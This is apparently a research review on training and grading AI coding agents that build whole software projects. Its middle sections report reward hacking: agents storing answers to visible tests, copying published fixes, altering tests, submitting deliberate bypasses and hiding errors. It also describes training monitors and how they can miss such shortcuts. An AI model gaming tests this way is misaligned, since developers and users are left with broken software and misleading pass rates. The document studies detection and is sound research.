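If each attempt at a task has a 2% chance of passing every test, all eight attempts in a group fail 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the time. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the model would learn nothing from those groups, although each attempt may have taken over a hundred turns. Doubling the group to 16 attempts still leaves 72% of groups without a passing attempt.

Strong models earn full reward more often. *From Repositories to Training Environments* sorted RepoFactory's tasks by implementation scope and measured how often its strong model, Qwen3.8-Max, earned full reward. The rate was 23.0% on the fifth of tasks with the smallest scope and 13.4% on the fifth with the largest. At those rates, a group of eight attempts would include no full reward 12% of the time on the smallest tasks and 32% on the largest.

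These are probably underestimates, because success rates differ within each fifth. If half the tasks had a success rate of 26.8% and the other half were impossible, the average would still be 13.4%, but every attempt would fail in 54% of the groups. A smaller model in training would also succeed less often than Qwen3.8-Max.

Training by imitation has a similar problem, since keeping only perfect attempts would leave few examples of large projects. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave each DeNovoSWE task a difficulty score between 0 and 1, combining the number of executable lines with ratings from two language models. They chose the weights that made this score track actual pass rates most closely. An attempt at the easiest tasks has to pass at least 90% of the tests to enter the training set. The cut-off falls to 85%, 80%, 70% and finally 60% as difficulty rises.

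The filter gave a score of 27.1% on NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 26.4% for the best fixed cut-off, 60% for every task. A looser version of the filter, with cut-offs from 80% down to 50%, gave 26.0%. These differences are small for a benchmark with 104 tasks, even averaged over three runs, so the exact cut-offs may not matter much. RepoFactory used a much simpler rule: it kept attempts that had a reward above 0.5 and passed its other quality checks.

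### What a pass rate can hide

Attempt D might be an excellent database, but if its main file tries to import `storge` instead of `storage`, Python stops before running any of its code and all 200 tests fail. The pass-rate rule then gives it the same reward as an empty folder, even though adding the missing letter could take it from 0 to 200 passing tests.

Suppose a database project has 200 tests, of which 160 cover queries on a single table, 30 cover joins and grouping, and 10 cover recovery after a crash. A database with no crash recovery can still score 95%. Another might recover perfectly but print dates in the wrong format, which fails 60 of the single-table tests and leaves it at 70%. The number of tests for each feature acts as a weight, although the developers who wrote them weren't deciding how much each feature should count. Giving each feature equal weight would help, but someone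 would have to assign the tests to features and decide whether crash recovery matters as much as sorting.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared pass-rate and all-or-nothing rewards on programming-contest problems. They trained three models with GRPO, and one of them with RLOO as well, changing only the reward in each comparison. The pass-rate reward gave no reliable benefit. With Qwen3-4B and GRPO, a single attempt was fully correct 44.2% of the time after pass-rate training and 46.4% after all-or-nothing training. With another model, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but the final scores were almost equal. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either.

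Li and colleagues examined 392 tasks, each with a group of attempts that had all failed. A judge model compared the failures with a correct solution and separated those that needed only a small repair from those that took a wrong approach. Both types appeared in 318 of the groups. In 116 of these, the best attempt with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best attempt that needed only a small repair.

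One problem was to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A program that multiplied all the numbers together and then divided by the one at each position passed 84% of the tests, but it ran out of time when the numbers grew too large. No small fix would make that approach work. Another program used the right method but had a logical error, and it received a lower reward.

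Pass rates may be a better guide for whole projects than for contest problems. A contest problem's tests all run the same short program on different inputs, whereas a database's tests for sorting and for joins mostly run different code. If the sorting tests pass, the agent can usually keep that code while it fixes the joins. Like the program that multiplies everything together, though, the database with a separate routine for each SQL keyword passes many tests and still needs a redesign before its features can work in combination.

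The all-or-nothing rule also had an advantage in these experiments that it would lack on whole projects. It provides no signal when every attempt in a group fails, and such groups were the minority here because the model, under either rule, solved about 77% of its training tasks in at least one attempt. At a success rate of 2%, the great majority of groups would have no success, and a misleading pass rate might be better than no signal.

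### How small errors in the tests add up

Suppose each of the 200 tests has a 0.5% chance of rejecting a correct design, and the tests err independently. (The rate is invented for illustration.) The chance that a correct database fails at least one test is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63%

Suppose a database project has 200 tests, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of wrongly failing a correct program. An all-or-nothing rule would then reject about 63% of correct databases, but only 5% of correct bug fixes checked by ten such tests. For the database, the verifier's J (the share of correct programs it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts) couldn't exceed 0.37, even if it never accepted a wrong program. The pass-rate rule is far more forgiving, since a correct database would fail only one test on average and lose 0.5% of its score.

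The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each test wrongly rejects programs independently of the others. If all 200 tests reject the same unusual designs, only 0.5% of correct databases fail. The rate for real suites is probably between the two figures, because several tests often depend on the same private function or output format. Removing tests would reduce these unfair failures, but it would also let more bugs through.

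Audits of smaller tasks show that such flaws are common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems from the 500-problem benchmark. These were problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One suite for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a new function called `get_annotation`. A solution without that name failed, even if it fixed the issue.
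- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task didn't ask for. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, described one bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

We can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because the tasks o3 failed would tend to be the unfair ones. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of all the problems are flawed, even though three experts had checked each one before the benchmark was released.

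At the time, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after a similar audit. An automated screen flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

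Some of these flaws don't cause false negatives. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. Models can also pass some broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark, so even by the lower count of broken tasks, at least 7.7% of the benchmark must be broken tasks that they pass. Weak tests can explain some of these passes, and models may also guess or remember a required name.

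These audits cover changes to existing programs, so their percentages don't apply directly to whole projects. Whole-project specifications usually list the names that the tests import, which would have prevented the pylint failure. But a larger test suite has more places where disagreements about behaviour can occur.

A training set with thousands of projects needs an audit that takes less work per project. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team uses a judge agent to decide whether a task's tests match its instructions. The agent reads the tests and runs commands inside the task's container. The best version saw worked examples and the original fix, and took the majority of three votes. Measured against human labels, its precision on this question was 75.9% and its recall 87.2%. If a positive verdict means that the tests match, as the label's name suggests, about a quarter of the tasks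 it approved had tests that didn't match, and it rejected about an eighth of the tasks whose tests did match.

The judge was much better at assessing whether the instructions were clear (100% precision, 83.1% recall) than at matching tests to instructions. Matching is harder because the judge has to work out what behaviour the tests cover, and it would presumably be harder still for a project with 200 tests and a long specification. However, a judge could flag individual tests for removal, so the rest of the project could still be used.

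### One score for dozens of turns

RepoFactory's training trajectories have a median of 64 agent turns. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, so if the model wrote an excellent query parser at turn 10 of attempt D and misspelled the import at turn 50, training would discourage both equally. Working out which actions deserve the reward or the blame is called credit assignment. With enough attempts, good parsers should turn up more often in successful databases and the errors in credit should average out, but each whole-project attempt takes a lot of compute.

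DeNovoSWE and RepoFactory trained their models only by imitation. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, have since used 3,675 DeNovoSWE tasks for reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per task. They discard a group if every attempt passes the same number of tests, or if all the attempts pass nearly all or nearly none. Their method also gives credit for progress along the way:

1. Whenever an action changes the project's files, the system repeats the change in a separate copy and runs the tests there. The agent keeps working in the meantime.
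2. It counts how many more or fewer tests pass than before. A gain counts for at most 3 tests and a loss for at most 6, and each test is worth 0.1.
3. Earlier turns receive part of the credit, because a successful edit often depends on the work before it. The share is 0.2 × 0.9ᵏ for a turn k steps earlier.
4. Each turn's credit is added to the advantage from the final result.

Suppose an edit at turn 40 makes three more tests pass. That turn gets a reward of 0.3, the turn before it gets 0.054, and turn 30 gets about 0.02. If the misspelled import at turn 50 then breaks 150 tests, that turn loses 0.6, and fixing the import later gains only 0.3. An agent therefore can't collect reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing its own code.

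The limits favour small edits, although a large one may be the better way to build a storage system. An edit that completes the storage code and makes 60 tests pass earns 0.3, no more than one that makes three pass. Reaching the same 60 in twenty separate steps could earn 6.0. The method also still counts tests, so an easy feature with many tests can still earn more than a hard one with few.

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B this way and compared it with other methods using the same agent program:

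| Training | NL2Repo-Bench | BeyondSWE-Doc2Repo |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| GRPO, final result only | 28.0% | 51.3% |
| Imitation of a stronger model on DeNovoSWE | 29.4% | 52.2% |
| GraphGPO, credit from comparing intermediate states across attempts | 30.1% | 52.4% |
| SWE-TRACE, final result plus a judge model's score | 30.9% | 51.9% |
| SWE-MILE, final result plus changes in tests passed | 33.1% | 54.7% |

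Inherited tests can work as a reward for reinforcement learning on whole projects, at least well enough to improve scores on two benchmarks. On NL2Repo-Bench, rewarding only the final result raised the score by 2.3 points, and adding credit for intermediate test results increased the gain to 7.4 points. The trained agent also needed fewer turns, averaging 90, compared with 124 after GRPO.

The gains may be smaller than they appear. Cui and colleagues saved a version of the model every five training steps and reported the best score, which tends to inflate the scores of every trained model in their experiments. The imitation model had learned with a different agent program, which may have put it at a disadvantage. RepoFactory's imitation training reached 46.4% from the same base model, with a different agent program and a stronger teacher, so it isn't yet clear that reinforcement learning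 can replace good examples.

The experiment also measured how long the tests take to run. Building a project took the agent about 29 minutes on average, and the final test run took five. That is a modest addition, but at DeNovoSWE's average of 205 tests it is less than one test a second, far slower than the ten a second assumed earlier for RepoFactory. Checking progress took much longer because each attempt needed about 27 further runs, or well over two hours of testing in total. Running four copies in parallel and letting the tests continue while other attempts were under way hid much of the delay, but the tests still used the same computing time.

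Intermediate rewards can come from checks other than tests. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), the agent first writes a plan, and a language model turns it into stages, each with conditions to meet. Code, including code in Lean, a language for formal proofs, checks the simpler conditions, and a judge model decides the others. GRPO then compares each stage with the same stage in other attempts, so it doesn't compare planning in one attempt with testing in another. Separate penalties apply to useless actions, such as repeating the same command.

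Wang and colleagues use these extra stage rewards only if every attempt in a group fails or at least 75% succeed. Otherwise, they rely on the final result, which already separates good attempts from bad ones. They trained on bug fixes and terminal tasks, and their models beat the originals on all three benchmarks combined. On whole projects, where groups with no success are much more common, the stage rewards would provide most of the signal. Training would then depend heavily on conditions that a language model wrote and, in part, judged.

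## What happens when an agent is optimised against the tests it can see?

A gap in a test suite does more harm when the agent can run the tests while it works. The agent can then keep editing until they pass, whether or not the rest of the software works.

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench in May 2026 to measure this. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The hidden tests, which combine the features that the visible tests check singly, play no part in choosing the final program. The main result for each program is the gap between two pass rates:

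gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The reference implementation passes both the visible and hidden test suites, so a perfect score with no gap between them is possible. The SQL database with a separate routine for each keyword passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

A coding agent (Codex, Claude Code or OpenCode) wrote each program, and an outer search program repeatedly prompted it to improve the result. The team tried three search programs. Linear always builds on the latest version. Autoresearch also works along a single line of versions but keeps the one with the best visible score. AIDE can branch from earlier versions and favours those with high visible scores. The team made about 2,000 runs in total.

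### How the gap grows with the project

Nearly every combination of agent and search program came close to passing all the visible tests, so the visible scores were a poor measure of quality. The hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores under all three search programs.

Larger projects had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference implementation's lines of code (the abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. A gap of 100 means that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

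Line count accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and part of the trend may come from how the team built the benchmark. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although the larger programs are about nine times as long. The small projects therefore have roughly ten visible tests per thousand lines, and the large ones have roughly one. SpecBench shows what happens when a project grows but the number of visible tests stays about the same. RepoFactory's projects have far more tests for their size, so the same trend might be much weaker there.

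The programming language also varies with task size. Seven of the nine smallest tasks are in Python, while the largest are all in C or Go. In C, one bad memory access can crash the whole program and fail many tests at once.

### Cheating or unfinished work?

A positive "reward hacking gap", as Zhao and colleagues call their measure, does not always mean that an agent gamed the tests. Their own examples show this, although they write that any positive gap reflects gaming.

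In one run, Codex had to build a C compiler but instead submitted a program that returned stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones, which is clearly reward hacking. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but AIDE selected the program with stored answers because it had the higher visible score.

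The SQL database's agent, by contrast, tried to implement every feature, but the features failed when a query combined them. The team says this agent was not deliberately hacking and that such failures were far more common than deliberate exploits. The database's 65-point gap still counts as reward hacking under the team's definition.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, is more careful about what it counts as hacking. Its monitor must find values copied from the tests or hard-coded answers in the program; passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not enough by itself.

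The results for different models also suggest that much of the gap is honest failure rather than deliberate exploitation of the tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, although they did about as well as stronger models on the visible tests. There is no obvious reason for weaker models to exploit the tests more, but they should find it harder to design a large program whose parts work together.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can appear even in a program whose developers never used SpecBench. The C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nobody had optimised it against the visible tests, so the 14.5-point gap can't come from gaming them. The compiler accepts invalid programs, and most of its failures were among the 61 hidden tests, out of 299, that use them.

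The median gap for agents using AIDE on the same task was 55 points, but we can't treat the difference of about 40 points as the effect of gaming. The supervised compiler had an advantage, because 150 of the hidden tests came from the suite its developers had used. The team doesn't report a fairer comparison, in which the same agent would build the compiler with and without access to the visible tests.

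The gap is also a poor way to rank programs. A program that doesn't run fails both suites and has a gap of zero. The genuine compiler had a gap of only 10 points but was still far from finished. The hidden score is more useful for judging a single program.

### Do more steps or more visible tests help?

More rounds of improvement didn't reliably close the gap, which suggests that it doesn't come only from stopping too early. Typical gaps stayed above zero throughout the runs, and the largest often widened. Codex and Claude Code began with fairly small gaps that grew in later steps.

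An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix to *SpecBench*, found a clearer effect on smaller programs. Agents had to speed up GPU kernels, short programs that run on graphics processors. The visible measure was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure exceeded the share that improved on the hidden one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

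Asking the agent to review its own work did not reliably reduce hacking. When the agent reviewed every apparent improvement for signs of hacking, the share of kernel tasks with gains only on the visible tests fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of tasks, involving scheduling and packing, the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

The obvious remedy for the SQL database is to make some of the combined queries visible. When the team did this, the gap for that task fell from 35 points to 9. The starting gap of 35 points is lower than the 65-point gap for the single database described earlier. The task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points, so the improvement is roughly three tests.

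On the C compiler, however, adding visible tests increased the gap by 25 points, and on several other tasks the gap hardly changed. The team suggests that extra tests help when the agent can combine the features but has had no reason to, and can make things worse when the combinations are too hard for it. This is plausible, but the paper compares only the gaps, and a gap can shrink either because the program got better or because the new visible tests were harder and lowered the visible score.

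### What happens when the model learns from its shortcuts?

In SpecBench, agents search for a better program, but no model is trained, so what they find on one task doesn't change how they behave on the next.

Training could preserve what a search finds. If a developer used the visible tests for rejection sampling and kept only programs that passed at least 90% of them, the training set would include the stored answers and leave out the genuine compiler.

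In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team studied the shortcuts agents take during reinforcement learning on bug fixes rather than whole projects. The team had already removed later commits from the project histories and blocked network access where the task didn't need it. Automated review of the training attempts still found suspicious behaviour. Some agents looked for a published solution, some changed the tests or how they were run, and some wrote code to suit particular visible tests.

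Looking for outside solutions was the only behaviour associated with a higher pass rate. Agents retrieved a solution in 4.32% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall. Attempts that interfered with the tests passed less often than average, perhaps because the safeguards worked or because agents mostly resorted to interference when they were already stuck.

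The team then added a monitor to the training. It works like this:

1. The system records each attempt's commands, network access, file edits and final patch.
2. The monitor compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the risk it poses and the response.
3. If an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the training algorithm applies a penalty to the tokens involved.
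4. At regular intervals, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent attempts and looks for new kinds of shortcut. The team adds recurring ones to the list.

The team used three bug-fix benchmarks to compare models trained with and without the monitor. A pass is "clean" if the model's code passes the tests and the monitor flags nothing. Each cell in the table gives the result without the monitor and then with it, and the last column is the sum of the other two.

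| Benchmark | Flagged passes | Clean passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The unmonitored model's pass rate is 7.7 points higher, so a developer who looked only at that number would choose the model that takes more shortcuts. The same problem appeared during training without the monitor, where the overall pass rate could keep rising while clean passes fell sharply near the end.

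Xiaomi used a similar correction in a later, larger training run, described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). For many coding tasks, a grading agent compares all attempts at a task and, if it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, sets that attempt's reward to 0. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, two of them with a copied fix. Without the correction, the average reward is 0.5 and all four passing attempts get a push of +0.5. With it, the average falls to 0.25, so the two genuine passes get +0.75 and the two copied ones get −0.25, the same as the failed attempts.

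Before training, Xiaomi also had an agent search the task environments for exploits and repaired the environments until the agent found none. During training, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts. Most of the report's examples concern repairs to existing projects, so this too is only indirect evidence about whole projects.

The grading agent may also have prevented some milder problems. Audits of models trained without it found that they increasingly hid errors, accepted input they should have rejected, and added code in case a test needed it. A model can learn these habits without seeing a leaked answer, because they sometimes turn a failing test into a passing one.

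### Who checks the monitor?

The Qwen Team uses the same monitor to help train the model and to decide which passes count as clean, so the 20-point rise in clean passes is hard to interpret. The model may have learned to fix more bugs by itself, as the team concludes. It may also have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect, in which case some passes were wrongly counted as clean.

The monitor could also have flagged honest work. One of the team's examples of suspicious behaviour is an agent creating its own test file to reproduce a bug, as programmers normally do. They note that such a file could affect the evaluation even if the agent meant no harm. If the monitor flagged many cases like this, the unmonitored model's honest success rate was higher than 40.22%, and part of the improvement came from avoiding harmless habits.

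The team compared its task-quality judge with human labels but reports no such comparison for the monitor, so we don't know how many shortcuts the monitor misses or how often it raises a false alarm. The very large fall in flagged passes is good evidence that the model stopped doing what the monitor penalised, but weaker evidence that it stopped taking shortcuts.

A human review of 200 randomly chosen clean passes would help. If 1.5% of all clean passes involved a shortcut, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in the sample. The team could also run both models where they could not access outside solutions, as it did when it disabled the network to test its whole-project models. If the monitored model still fixed many more bugs, its improvement would be real.

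Another option is to keep one check out of training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this design with smaller models and programming-contest problems. A lenient evaluator supplies the reward, while a strict one is used only to audit the results. A difference between their pass rates can therefore reveal hacking that the reward misses.

Research on detection gives some reason to trust automated monitors, but not to assume that they catch everything. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several detection methods with human review on small programming problems. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, which are presumably the easiest to detect, and hidden tests added very little. Zhao and colleagues cite a harder test, the TRACE dataset, which covers 54 categories of hack and on which GPT-5.2 had a detection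 rate of only 63%.

### What can hidden tests and monitors each catch?

Hidden tests added little in *EvilGenie* but revealed a great deal in SpecBench, probably because the two benchmarks look for different problems. One looks for cheating on short programs. In the other, most of the failures come from large programs whose parts don't work together. Four versions of the SQL database illustrate the difference:

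| How the agent made the database | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote separate routines that don't work together | pass | fail | nothing to flag |
| Stored the answers to the visible tests | pass | fail | may flag it |
| Copied the original project's code | pass | pass | may flag it |
| Built a complete database from the specification | pass | pass | nothing to flag |

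Hidden tests catch the separate routines and the stored answers, whatever the agent intended, but not a copied database, because the copied code works. A monitor can catch the copying if it leaves a trace, but it has nothing to flag when an agent tries honestly and writes a flawed database. Code that the model reproduced from memory would also be hard for the monitor to detect.

If hidden tests supply the reward, a model can learn to neglect whatever they rarely check, even though it never reads them. SpecBench avoids this because its hidden tests never influence the agent or the search. A developer who used those tests as a reward would need another set to measure the gap.

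### Evidence from large projects

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined hidden tests with checks for cheating. Thirteen of their 20 tasks involve reproducing a library or a product, such as a C compiler or a chat service. They estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task. They gave each of 13 combinations of model and agent program five attempts at every task, for a total of 1,300.

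The checks vary by task. Some confirm that the agent hasn't changed protected files or tools, and others look for a forbidden copy of the original software. If any check fails, the reward is 0 regardless of the test results. Before release, the team also had agents search for ways to cheat, and fixed 12 exploits the agents found.

A language model then helped review every attempt. In 13.8% of them, the agent appeared to try to exploit the task. In 10.2%, or 132 attempts, it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. None of these earned a reward.

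This is encouraging, but the cheating checks may not have caught all 132. Desai and colleagues count a bypass as detected whenever the reward is 0, so some of these programs may have failed the ordinary hidden tests instead. No combination of model and agent program solved more than 30% of the tasks, and honest attempts usually failed too. The researchers also don't know how many exploits their reviewing model missed. They describe the figures as lower bounds because an agent that fits its program to the visible tests may leave no obvious trace.

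Bypass rates differed greatly between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, although both are strong models. In SpecBench, by contrast, the gap tended to shrink as models became more capable. This is another reason to distinguish deliberate exploitation from failure to integrate features.

On the same task, attempts to exploit the verifier used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest attempts. During training, the model could therefore find a successful shortcut much more easily than a working compiler.

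SWE-Marathon tests finished models, so no model has been rewarded for getting past its checks. None of these studies compares training on whole projects with and without a monitor. The Qwen Team's bug-fix experiment is the closest evidence, but a monitor would have much more to read on a whole project. The median attempt in SWE-Marathon used 7.6 million tokens. Most of those were earlier material that the agent program sent again at each step, but the monitor would still have to follow hours of work.

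## Can another agent inspect the project and grade it?

A monitor reads the record of how an agent worked, whereas an evaluator agent grades the finished project. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts a judge model as an agent only if it explicitly gathers evidence or verifies a particular claim, then uses the result in its verdict. An ordinary judge model that gives only its general opinion of the code doesn't qualify, even if several copies answer in different assigned roles.

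*The Verification Horizon*, which proposed this kind of verifier for whole projects, also provides most of the evidence on how well one works.

### From a specification to a score

The evaluator gets the specification and the generated project, and then works like this:

1. It breaks the specification into a checklist of requirements that it can check one at a time. For the SQL database, one item might be that `HAVING` keeps only the groups that meet its condition, and another that `COUNT(dept)` skips missing values.
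2. It checks the project against each item, by running code where it can, and marks the item as a pass or a fail.
3. It reports the checklist pass rate, which is the share of items that pass.
4. It also gives the project an overall score. A score of 8 or more means that the project passes as a whole.

The Qwen Team added the overall score because some items matter more than others. Suppose a database passes 19 of 20 items, and the one it fails is saving changes to disk. Its checklist pass rate is 95%, but it loses everything the user enters. An evaluator can give it a low overall score for that failure.

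### How to tell whether the scores are any good

The team tested its evaluator on the 104 tasks of NL2Repo-Bench, because each comes with the original library's tests. The team ran these tests on projects written by six models and kept up to four projects per task, choosing ones whose test scores differed as much as possible. The evaluator then graded the same projects, and the team measured how closely its grades followed the test scores.

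Take the four databases from the earlier comparison of reward rules. D is the one with a misspelled import, which stops the whole program from running. The evaluator's scores are invented:

| Database | Share of tests passed | Evaluator's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 8 |
| B | 0.95 | 9 |
| C | 0.60 | 6 |
| D | 0.00 | 6 |

Best-of-N accuracy is how often the project the evaluator ranks highest also passes the most tests. Here the evaluator ranks B above A, so this task counts as a miss. Regret is the best project's test score minus the chosen project's, which here is 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05.

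Kendall's tau uses every pair of projects whose test scores differ. A pair counts +1 if the evaluator and the tests agree on which project is better, −1 if they disagree, and 0 if the evaluator gives both the same score. Four databases make six pairs. The evaluator is wrong about A and B, has C and D tied, and is right about the other four:

tau = (4 − 1) / 6 = 0.5

A tau of 1 means the evaluator ranks the projects exactly as the tests do, and a tau of 0 means it agrees with the tests on the order of two projects as often as it disagrees.

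Tau and regret can change independently. If the evaluator had tried to start database D and given it a 1, tau would rise to 4/6, or about 0.67, but the evaluator would still pick B, so the regret would stay at 0.05.

### Five versions of the instructions

The first instructions told the evaluator to write a checklist, verify each item by reviewing the code, and report. The team then found four bad habits and revised the instructions after each:

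- The evaluator often read the code without running anything, or wrote a few trivial tests. Plausible but incorrect code passed.
- Once it did run tests, it mostly tested single functions. Projects that couldn't start at all, like database D, still got high scores.
- It forgot its role. Sometimes it repaired the project before grading it, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or argued that a failed test didn't matter because the program's behaviour was acceptable anyway.
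- It read large parts of the code when it needed only the entry points and the interfaces, which left less room for the rest of its work.

Version 5 then added long lists of forbidden commands and further procedural rules. With Qwen-Plus as the evaluator, the results were:

| Version | What it added | Best-of-N accuracy | Regret | Tau | Correlation, overall score | Correlation, checklist rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
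| 1 | Run tests | 57.9% | 0.086 | 0.379 | 0.489 | 0.503 |
| 2 | Test the whole program | 63.9% | 0.088 | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.623 |
| 3 | Don't repair or excuse the code | 62.4% | 0.081 | 0.440 | 0.556 | 0.599 |
| 4 | Read less of the code | 67.4% | 0.089 | 0.473 | 0.598 | 0.562 |
| 5 | Many more detailed rules | 59.6% | 0.098 | 0.471 | 0.541 | 0.516 |

The team chose version 4 and concluded that instructions should be detailed but not too detailed. The steady rise in tau over the first four versions supports making them detailed. The best-of-N figures are less reliable, because with about 100 tasks, chance can easily move such a percentage by five points. In the later comparison of models, version 4 scored only 62.6% with Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is apparently the model used for this table too. That is below version 2's score here.

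Version 4 also had slightly more regret than version 1. It chose the best project more often, but its misses were worse. Dividing regret by the share of misses gives an average loss per miss of about 20 percentage points of the tests for version 1 and 27 for version 4.

The team chose version 4 using the same 104 tasks that it used to report the results, so version 4's lead is probably partly due to luck. Other researchers can't easily test version 4 on new tasks, because the paper includes the prompts for its other judges but not for this one.

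Version 4's advice to read less code also partly conflicts with one reason for having an evaluator, its ability to look for corner cases in a particular implementation. The database described earlier has room for only 1,024 groups, but an evaluator that reads only its entry points and interfaces has no more reason to test it with 2,000 than the author of an ordinary test suite does.

### The overall score or the checklist?

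The team uses the overall score as its main signal and says it correlates far better with the tests than the checklist pass rate does. But in the team's table, the checklist pass rate correlates better for versions 1 to 3, and version 2's checklist pass rate has the highest correlation, 0.623. Under version 4, the overall score correlates better for all four models the team tried, but only by 0.01 to 0.05.

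A checklist is much easier to audit than an overall score. If the evaluator marks `COUNT(dept)` as failed, anyone can run the query to see whether the evaluator was right, but there is no such direct way to check a score of 7. The evidence gives little reason to give up that advantage, though some weighting of the items would help, as the example of the database that doesn't save its data shows.

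### Which model makes the best evaluator?

The team gave the version 4 instructions to four models. The last two columns cover the projects that each evaluator scored 8 or higher:

| Evaluator | Best-of-N accuracy | Regret | Tau | Tests passed by accepted projects | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.052 | 0.579 | 61.5% | 139 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.054 | 0.553 | 59.5% | 129 |
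| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.080 | 0.493 | 61.0% | 133 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.087 | 0.420 | 61.1% | 118 |

Picking one of four projects at random would find the best one about 25% of the time, so all four models can tell good projects from bad ones. On average, Opus's choice passed only about five percentage points fewer tests than the best available project. That would be very useful for choosing among a few attempts when no tests exist.

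Grading would probably be harder during reinforcement learning. The projects in this study came from six models of different strengths, and the team selected them for their varied test scores. In reinforcement learning, all the attempts at a task come from one model and may be much more alike. An evaluator that had partly learned to recognise the style of stronger models could also no longer use that clue.

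Reinforcement learning depends on how the evaluator ranks attempts. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.579 would mean that Opus ordered 79% of pairs correctly. The scores also have to differ, because the model would learn nothing from an evaluator that gives every attempt a 3, even if it is right that none is finished.

Rejection sampling tolerates more evaluator error, at least when there are plenty of attempts to choose from, because the evaluator can discard some good projects as long as it keeps few bad ones. On this measure the four models were nearly the same, even though their rankings differed a lot. DeepSeek's accepted projects passed slightly more tests than those of Qwen 3.7 Plus, and the team takes this as a sign that good ranking doesn't guarantee good filtering. A gap of 1.6 points between sets of about 120 projects is weak support for that claim, though it may be true.

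The accepted projects still failed almost 40% of their tests. Even the 30 projects that Opus gave a 10 failed 28%. Either the evaluators were too lenient or many of the tests were unfair, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

Evaluators also vary from run to run. Best-of-N accuracy for Qwen 3.7 Plus varied by about ±10 points across repeated tests, while Opus was the most stable. Some runs never produced a report that the team's software could read. A training system would have to discard such an attempt, run the evaluator again, or make up a reward.

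### Checking the evaluator against the tests it would replace

All of these figures measure agreement with inherited tests. This is a reasonable first check, since an evaluator whose scores were unrelated to the tests would be hard to trust. But it can't show that the evaluator is better than the tests, because any disagreement counts against the evaluator.

Suppose two databases pass 98% and 97% of the tests, but the evaluator ranks the first one lower because it crashes on 2,000 groups, a case no test covers. The evaluator found the kind of error it is supposed to find, but this pair counts as −1 in Kendall's tau. An evaluator that correctly excuses a database for lacking `_split_where` can lose points in the same way.

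To settle this, people could take 100 pairs of projects that the tests and the evaluator ranked differently and work out which project in each pair was better. That would show how often each ranking was wrong when the two disagreed. The team reports no such check for this evaluator.

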